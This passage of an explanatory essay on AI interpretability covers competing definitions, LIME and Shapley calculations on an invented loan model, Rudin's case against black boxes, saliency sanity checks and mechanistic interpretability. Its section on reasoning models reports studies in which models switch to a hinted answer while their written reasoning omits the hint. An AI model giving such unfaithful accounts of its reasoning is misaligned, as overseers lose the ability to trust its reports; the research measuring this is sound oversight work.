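| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: passive or active | interpretable | explainable, not interpretable | not interpretable; explainable if its reasons make its functioning clear |
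| Gilpin and colleagues: simple or complete | both | interpretable, not explainable | interpretable at most |
| Gambhir and colleagues: structure or subject matter | both | partly interpretable; explainable if the list fits knowledge of lending | neither |
| Zhong: deriving or conveying meaning | both | model hardly interpretable; decision explainable | unresolved if its own prose is the only evidence |
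| Erasmus and colleagues: explanation or a clearer one | both | explainable without the tool, which adds an interpretation | explainable; interpretable if someone can produce a clearer explanation |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | explainable if the software reports the factors | explainable if the list is understandable | explainable if it names factors that influenced the decision |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | explainable | explainable if the audience comprehends the reasons | explainable if the audience comprehends the reasons |
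| NIST: mechanism or meaning | both, if applicants know what the score means | interpretable if the list tells people why; explainable as far as the lender can describe the mechanism | possibly interpretable; explainable only if the developer describes the mechanism |

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Authors disagree most directly about which property implies the other. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are always interpretable. Zhong reports that a larger group of authors hold roughly the reverse, that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its results by default. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues allow for models that are explainable without being interpretable, but Gambhir and colleagues say this never happens.

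The network with the attribution tool shows that these statements need not be rival claims about models. All these authors could expect the same behaviour from the network and agree that nobody can follow its calculations, that people can read the list, and that the list won't let them predict most other decisions. But under Leblanc's definitions the network is explained but not interpretable, because the understanding comes from the tool. Gilpin and colleagues would call it interpretable but not explainable, because the list is simple and incomplete.

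Other conflicts are also just differences in wording. Gilpin and colleagues call a full list of parameters a complete explanation that people can't interpret, and Erasmus and colleagues call it an explanation that people can't understand. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanism and "interpretability" for the meaning, while Gambhir and colleagues use the terms in almost exactly the opposite way.

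A disagreement over definitions can have practical consequences, because the definition determines what a lender must provide if it promises "explainability". Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, the lender could keep that promise by handing over the model's weights. Gilpin and colleagues would require an account that is both readable and accurate. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a good reason might be enough even if it played no part in the decision.

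Whatever words people use, researchers can investigate three factual questions by experiment: whether an account of a given model can be both simple and accurate, whether an explanation identifies what actually influenced the decision, and whether the intended audience understands it. The answer to the first varies with the task. Gilpin and colleagues think it is difficult for an account to be both simple and accurate, while Rudin and colleagues found small models that predict about as well as complex ones on some tables of data.

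Gambhir and colleagues also conjecture that any model with scientific or predictive value must have something explainable or partially interpretable about it. This is a factual claim, but a weak one, because almost any regularity in a model's behaviour could count as "something", and so a counterexample is hard to imagine.

### How to read a paper that uses these words

A paper's methods are often a better guide to its usage than its definitions, since authors may define a term in two ways or set their own distinction aside. Authors may call the model, one of its outputs or the explanation itself interpretable or explainable, so it helps to identify which they mean before checking what they did. If they restricted the model before or during training, they are probably writing about built-in interpretability. If they ran a tool on a trained model, they are writing about post-hoc explanation,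 whichever word they use.

The word "explainability" is a slightly more reliable guide to what an author means than "interpretability". Leblanc observes that authors often write "interpretability" when they mean what Leblanc calls explainability, but rarely do the reverse. Official documents need more careful reading, because NIST defines the terms differently from most researchers and ISO/IEC use one word for all these meanings.

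It also helps to look at how a paper measured success and restate its claim without either word. A paper might report that a new method "improves the interpretability of credit models". If the test was whether the method's attributions for a trained network stayed the same across repeated runs, the claim becomes "the method gives consistent lists of contributions", which doesn't establish that the lists are correct or that applicants understand them. If the test instead timed loan officers as they used a model limited to five whole-number weights, the claim becomes "officers can work out the model's decisions by hand in so many seconds". These results can't be compared on a single scale, even if both papers use the same word in their titles.

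## Whether an explanation given afterwards states the real cause

An explanation can be readable, consistent and convincing and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit-scoring explanation that cites the applicant's employment stability, although the model does not use it. Many applicants would believe this explanation, because a human lender might well consider their job. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise ties faithfulness to what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same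 input.

A faithful explanation can also look absurd. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. The paper's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism, so the word was a strong predictor in that data. Someone who judged explanations by how sensible they sound would have rejected this one and kept trusting the program.

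### Fitting a simple model around one decision

The explanation of the newsgroup program came from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to a black box's outputs.

Suppose the lender now uses a neural network that gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and refuses anyone above 0.5. One applicant has missed payments, a court judgment for unpaid debt and a low income, and scores 0.9. LIME would explain this in five steps:

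1. Describe the applicant by features that a person can understand, each of which is either present or absent. Here, "absent" means that the applicant has an ordinary value instead, such as no missed payments or an average income.
2. Create variants of the applicant with some of the features absent.
3. Run the network on every variant.
4. Give more weight to the variants that are closer to the real applicant.
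5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results and present its coefficients as the explanation.

With many features there are too many variants to try, so LIME takes a random sample, but three features give only eight variants. The scores below are invented, and a variant's weight halves with each absent feature.

| Features present | Refusal score | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 | 1 |
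| Missed payments, low income | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Judgment, low income | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Missed payments, judgment | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| Judgment | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| Low income | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| None | 0.2 | 1/8 |

The fit makes this sum over all variants *z* as small as possible, where *f* is the network, *g* is the linear model and π is the weight:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The best linear model starts at 0.42 and adds 0.17 for missed payments, 0.17 for the judgment and 0.20 for low income. Income adds the most, but with an average income the applicant would still score 0.7 and the lender would still refuse. The score falls below 0.5 only if both the missed payments and the judgment are removed, which lowers it to 0.4. By Halpern's 2015 definition, those two together are the cause of the refusal, and income is not part of it.

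LIME goes wrong here because the network isn't linear. Either missed payments or a judgment adds 0.5 to the score, but having both adds nothing more, which no set of fixed coefficients can reproduce. The surrogate even gets the applicant's own score slightly wrong, at 0.96. The ranking also depends on how steeply the weights fall. If all eight variants count equally, missed payments and the judgment get 0.25 each, and income, still at 0.20, drops to last.

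Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled variants and telling the user the result. The choice of features also limits what an explanation can show. For example, a list of the patches in a photograph cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

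### Dividing a prediction among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes how they apply to models, with the features as the players and the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction as the payout.

The calculation starts from the average case, adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. This is repeated for every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average change across all of them. Suppose the average score in the lender's example is 0.2, which is also the score of an applicant with none of the three features. In three of the six possible orders, missed payments are added before the judgment and raise the score by 0.5. In the other three, the judgment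 has already raised it by 0.5, so missed payments add nothing. Their Shapley value is therefore 0.25, and so is the judgment's. Low income adds 0.2 in every order. The three values sum to 0.7, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the average of 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this idea in their method, SHAP, and proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these as local accuracy (the contributions add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature contributes nothing) and consistency (a feature's contribution does not shrink when the model relies on it more).

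The proof concerns how to divide credit fairly, which may not be what the applicant wants to know. Missed payments tie for the largest share of the credit, yet clearing them alone would leave the score at 0.9. Exact values also take a lot of computation, because 20 features can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. SHAP therefore approximates them. Its general-purpose version uses a LIME-style fit that assumes the features are independent and the model is linear. Martens and colleagues give an example in which an approximation, run twice on the same applicant with different random numbers, produces two different sets of important features.

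### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on methods like these for decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about parole or medical treatment. The argument has three premises:

1. People who make or face a high-stakes decision need the reasons that actually produced it.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model must misdescribe the model somewhere, so people cannot be sure that it gives those reasons.
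3. Interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.

If all three are true, an explained black box adds a risk of error and no benefit. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

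### Actual reasons and human reasons

Rudin's main example of why actual reasons matter is COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Many may not know this, and a published formula would show them. COMPAS also needs 130 or more answers for each defendant, and if 1% of these contain a typing error, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their file. A defendant who does not know which answers affected the score can hardly tell which errors to contest.

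But people seldom get such complete reasons from one another. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. To understand why, it is enough to know that the councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Nobody would scan their brains. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a machine's decision will often be enough to judge whether the decision was justified. The account should describe something like beliefs and goals, and let people predict the system's behaviour at least as accurately as human reasons predict human behaviour. It may be highly idealised and need not describe the network's calculations.

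An account can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin describes how the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and, because that model used race, concluded that COMPAS did too. But race was correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model could predict the scores partly from race even if COMPAS never used it. Zerilli's condition can exclude this mistake if the predictions must also hold for unusual cases. Changing only a defendant's race would change the linear model's output but not the score from a formula that ignores race.

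Zerilli's comparison therefore does not justify naming inputs that the model does not use. It also sets a rather low standard, since Zerilli grants that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives. A lender can rerun its model with a different income and see whether the decision changes, so applicants can reasonably expect more faithful reasons for a model's decision than for a loan officer's. US law already requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues read it as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

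### A surrogate that agrees nine times out of ten

For the second premise, Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs. Rudin adds that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people cannot trust the explanations or the black-box model.

Suppose the lender imitates its network with a small decision tree, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants. For the other 100, the tree might give reasons for approving someone whom the network refused. The lender can at least find these 100 by comparing the two models' decisions. The tree's explanations for the 900 are harder to check, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. The tree might refuse an applicant for low income when the network's refusal depended on a court judgment.

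A rule can also agree with the network 90% of the time and explain none of its refusals. If the network refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with it about the other 900 but is wrong about everyone who might ask why they were refused.

One objection to Rudin is that science often uses models that are false but useful. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well and helps students see why a heated gas expands. A decision tree that is right about 900 applicants might similarly help an auditor understand the network's general tendencies. Zerilli mentions a risk assessment tool that uses 137 variables, though other researchers could predict its results from just age and number of previous convictions. An explanation using only those two variables captures most of what the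 tool does, even though it leaves out nearly everything in it.

This defence works for people who know where the simplification fails, as physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure. An applicant who has only a refusal letter cannot tell whether the tree is reliable in their case. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would suit the auditor and warn the applicant.

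The second premise is also too broad. Like Leblanc's claim that explanations are necessarily wrong, it holds for surrogates but not for exact statements about one decision, such as "with no missed payments and no judgment, you would have scored 0.4". Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason. The smallest change that would reverse a decision varies from person to person, and it does not show how to combine the model's output with facts that are not in the database. These limits make the statements incomplete, but they are still faithful.

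### The accuracy trade-off

Rudin disputes many researchers' assumption that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. She calls it a myth and points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, from a US defence research agency, is not based on data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it revealed problems in the data that the team could then correct.

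A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to find the very small model that predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The comparison is good evidence against using a secret formula but weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

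Rudin and colleagues found that simple models were competitive on tables of data. They concede that neural networks have an advantage with images, sound and text, but they think interpretable neural networks can match other neural networks on images.

Language is the hardest case for Rudin's third premise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that its developers trained to be interpretable. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "state elections", and designed the model's last stage so that the score of every candidate word is a sum:

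word score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

The concepts' contributions are terms in the model's calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Using concepts also reduced performance by only a small, fixed amount as the developers increased the computation a thousandfold.

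These results suggest that making a model interpretable reduces its performance less than many people assumed. Yet Steerling-8B is far from interpretable in the way the CORELS rules are, because a large neural network still works out which concepts apply. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a concept labelled "sports" may carry hidden information about gender, in which case the label would be misleading even though the number was right. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for loan records and criminal histories, but for language, nobody has built a model that a person can follow from start to finish and that performs as well as a neural network.

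### Testing explanations against the model

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classification. In one test, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

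The plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation between the original and new pixel values fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. But the shape of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

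*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. It used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct part of the image was known in advance. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test is therefore suspect, but it may still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test does not guarantee a good explanation either. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky in which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

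Researchers can also compare explanation methods with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

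Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse with news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. With images, agreement depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

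Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists and researchers which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the lender's network, LIME with steep weights ranks income first and Shapley values rank it last. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so the question "Which feature mattered most?" has no single answer until someone specifies what "mattered" means.

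The measures used to decide which explanation is more faithful can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how well the model's output is preserved when only the cited features remain. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those features are removed. Infidelity measures the gap between the changes in output that an attribution predicts and the changes that occur.

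Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the case of the refused applicant. Suppose one explanation cites only the missed payments and another cites only the low income. The score is 0.7 with only the missed payments and 0.4 with only the low income, so the missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the missed payments leaves the score at 0.9, while removing the low income reduces it to 0.7, so the low income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. An explanation that cites both the missed payments and the judgment does well on both measures, because the score is 0.7 with only those two and 0.4 without them.

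Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, and that people have to justify a measure by the purpose of the explanation. Removing a feature also poses a technical problem, because it can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's response may then be poor evidence of how it treats real cases. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem by training Steerling-8B on text with missing words.

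*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was weak for the size of the effect (0.26) and statistically indistinguishable from zero for its direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down (−0.05).

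### Reasons that language models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to be the model's own account of how it reached the answer. Researchers can test that account by introducing something that they know changes the answer, then checking whether the text mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with each of six hints at a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words made the model switch to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

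The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation.

A second method classified the same cases by searching for key phrases and having three other models vote on the unclear ones. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. This is probably because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. A single percentage may therefore not show whether the researchers measured how often the text mentions the cause or how often the text presents that cause as the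 reason for the answer.

The reasoning is also often more informative than the answer that follows it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint. Only the reasoning referred to it in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. People who see only the final answer would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases.

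Training can affect whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning has a causal effect on its answer. In the paper's examples, two models answer correctly without a hint and switch to the wrong answer when given one, but only the model trained by this method mentions the hint. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

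Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning counts as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reasoning can be misleading and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that tests with hints confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network, and it may leave out the hint. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Allowing the models to generate more text raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

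Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Similarly, a loan officer whose manager hints at a refusal may read the file more harshly, notice the missed payments and refuse because of them. The officer's written reasons led to the refusal, although they leave out the manager. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as text through which the question must affect the answer. The officer's reasons would meet that definition, but a justification written after a model had reached its answer directly would not.

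Both sides could therefore be right about the same text, because they are asking different questions about it. Zaman and Srivastava's evidence shows that the written steps can be real causes of the answer. But when researchers add a hint and change nothing else that matters, the hint is what causes the model's answer to change. A text that omits the hint leaves out why the model gave this answer instead of its earlier one, even if every sentence in the text influenced the result.

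## Mechanistic interpretability and its definition of understanding a network

When AI safety researchers write "interpretability", they often mean mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's outputs by the internal steps that produce them. Researchers in this field characteristically test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. However, in experiments from 2025, many incompatible mechanisms passed the same test. A mechanism that passes may also be too complex for anyone to follow.

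### From saliency maps to reverse engineering

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah wanted to distinguish the work in this field from saliency maps. At the time, machine learning research was mostly about images, and interpretability research was mostly about saliency. Many researchers had begun to doubt saliency, partly because of tests like those by Adebayo and colleagues.

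Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which no longer contains the variable names that made the original code readable. The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations (the numbers its units hold during a calculation) correspond to the program's memory. A saliency map describes how a network behaves near one input, and there are far too many possible inputs to study one by one. The parameters, however, are a finite description of how the network behaves on every input. Olah expects the task to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program and warns against expecting short answers.

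Some of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Specialists in language processing had been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016, but a separate community of AI safety researchers formed around the new term. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings: the study of a network's causal mechanisms, any study of its internals, the work of the AI safety community, and all interpretability research on AI.

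The difference between the first two matters most for judging evidence. A probe, for example, is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probes are older than the term, but people now often class them as mechanistic. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

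### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A very small network for the lender can illustrate all four conditions. It has two middle units, *u* and *v*:

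u = 2 × income

v = 3 × missed payments

score = u − v

The network gives the same scores as the lender's formula. (Units often also turn negative numbers into zero, but neither of these can be negative.)

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it. "The score was 2 because *v* was 6" is model-level, but "The lender refused because its website rejects applications without a payslip" is not, because the website is outside the network. A language model's network only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. The larger system also includes the procedure that picks one and any tools, such as web search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore class reading a model's chain of thought as a system-level method.

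An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. The unit *v* exists, and anyone with access to the network can read its value. The explanation that the network's "caution" increased fails unless some quantity inside the network corresponds to caution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation fails because the aether does not exist, even though it gives a cause for each event.

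A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken series of steps from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and so lengthens the rod. Saying that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated cites a law but leaves out these steps. For the refused applicant, "two missed payments made *v* equal 6, which the network subtracted from 8" is a causal-mechanistic explanation, while "people with a high *v* usually get refused" reports only a correlation.

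This condition is demanding, and most early work in the field would not qualify if researchers insisted on a complete path from input to output. One of the field's best-known discoveries is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and retrieving the letter that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this explains only part of the process. A complete account would also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved letter into a prediction.

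*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation falsifiable if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "Setting *v* to zero will raise this applicant's score from 2 to 8" is falsifiable, but "The unit *v* contributes to the assessment in a way that depends on context" is not, because it fits any result.

An explanation can meet these conditions and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for accuracy is explanatory faithfulness, which is the extent to which the intermediate values that an explanation gives for each layer match the network's actual values over some set of inputs. Matching outputs are not enough. Suppose the lender buys another network, in which

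u = 2 × income + missed payments

v = 4 × missed payments

score = u − v

Each missed payment now adds one point through *u* and takes off four through *v*, so every applicant gets the same score as before. This is the mixed network, and the earlier one is the separated network. For the refused applicant, the explanation "*u* is the income part of the score and *v* is the missed payments part" gives *u* = 8 and *v* = 6. These values match the separated network, but in the mixed network *u* is 10 and *v* is 8.

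### Changing one quantity inside the network

Researchers cannot determine the role of each unit in a large network just by inspecting it, so they intervene. They run the network on one input, replace an internal value with the value it takes for another input, hold the other values in that layer fixed, and let the network finish its calculation.

The researcher tests the claim that *v* alone carries the effect of missed payments by running each network on the refused applicant, but with *v* replaced by its value for someone with the same income and a clean record. If the claim is right, the score should rise to 8, because the network should now compute it as if the applicant had missed no payments.

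| Network and run | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated, refused applicant | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Separated, clean record | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Separated, refused applicant with *v* replaced | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed, refused applicant | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mixed, clean record | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed, refused applicant with *v* replaced | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The claim is true of the separated network and false of the mixed one, where *u* still includes two points from the missed payments.

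A researcher who recorded only the decisions would have missed this, because the lender would approve a score of 8 or 10. For an applicant with an income of 2 and two missed payments, replacing *v* in the mixed network gives a score of 6, which is an approval, while the claim predicts a score of 4, which is a refusal. Researchers summarise many such tests as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. The claim's accuracy for the mixed network is 50% when measured by decisions on these two applicants.

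The claim still holds for combinations of units. In the mixed network, *u* − *v*/4 always equals the income part of the score and 3*v*/4 always equals the missed payments part. For the refused applicant, these parts are 8 and 6. If the researcher sets the missed payments part to zero, keeps the income part at 8 and calculates the matching unit values, *u* becomes 8, *v* becomes 0 and the score is 8, as predicted. The mixed network therefore also calculates an income part and a missed payments part, but spreads them over both units.

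Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, allows such translations, called alignment maps. Under this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes inside the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver is named first or second, and then outputs the other name. To test it, the researchers replaced the part of the model's middle layer that supposedly held this record with the corresponding part from another sentence. If the giver is named first in that other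 sentence, the model should now answer "Kristi".

A linear alignment map only takes weighted sums of units, as in the loan example. With this kind of map, accuracy was nearly perfect for the largest model tested (410 million parameters), but only once the model was fully trained. Earlier in training, accuracy was lower and roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned something like the algorithm.

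### A map that makes any algorithm fit

Sutter and colleagues then allowed more complex, non-linear maps. With these, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models, which had random weights and could not do the task. They measured accuracy on examples not used to fit the maps, so memorisation alone does not explain the result. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, though less accurately than to the untrained ones.

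They also proved that, under certain assumptions, whenever an algorithm and a network solve the same task, some alignment map fits the algorithm to the network. The two most important assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer's values. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from a layer's values, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the layer to values that make the network give that answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

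The proof shows that such a map exists, but it does not show that anyone can find it. In another experiment, small networks judged whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For an algorithm that compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on random networks. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that this was because the maps were too small, not because the information was missing.

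Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but evidence suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They compare this with an older, unresolved dispute over whether a complex probe finds information in a network or learns the task itself. An untrained network is at least a useful control. The linear result on the largest Pythia model passes this check, but the non-linear one does not.

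This difficulty also affects explanatory faithfulness, because whether an explanation's intermediate values "closely match" the network's depends on what mapping is allowed between them. The explanation about income and missed payments is unfaithful to the mixed network if the values must match directly, but perfectly faithful if a linear map is allowed. If any map is allowed, almost any explanation could be faithful.

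### Thousands of mechanisms in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is true.

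They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits in a network with two middle layers of three units each. They then assigned a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each unit in a way that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 different assignments, or about 45,500 in total.
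- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the predicted effects. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different places altogether.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of units in each middle layer rose from two to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

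These are toy networks, and a language model might have fewer valid explanations because it has to use its units for so many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes the same problem in other research, where two teams analysed the same model on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

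Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each successful network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can get closer to. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that it would similarly be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted a network's activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, but was wrong.

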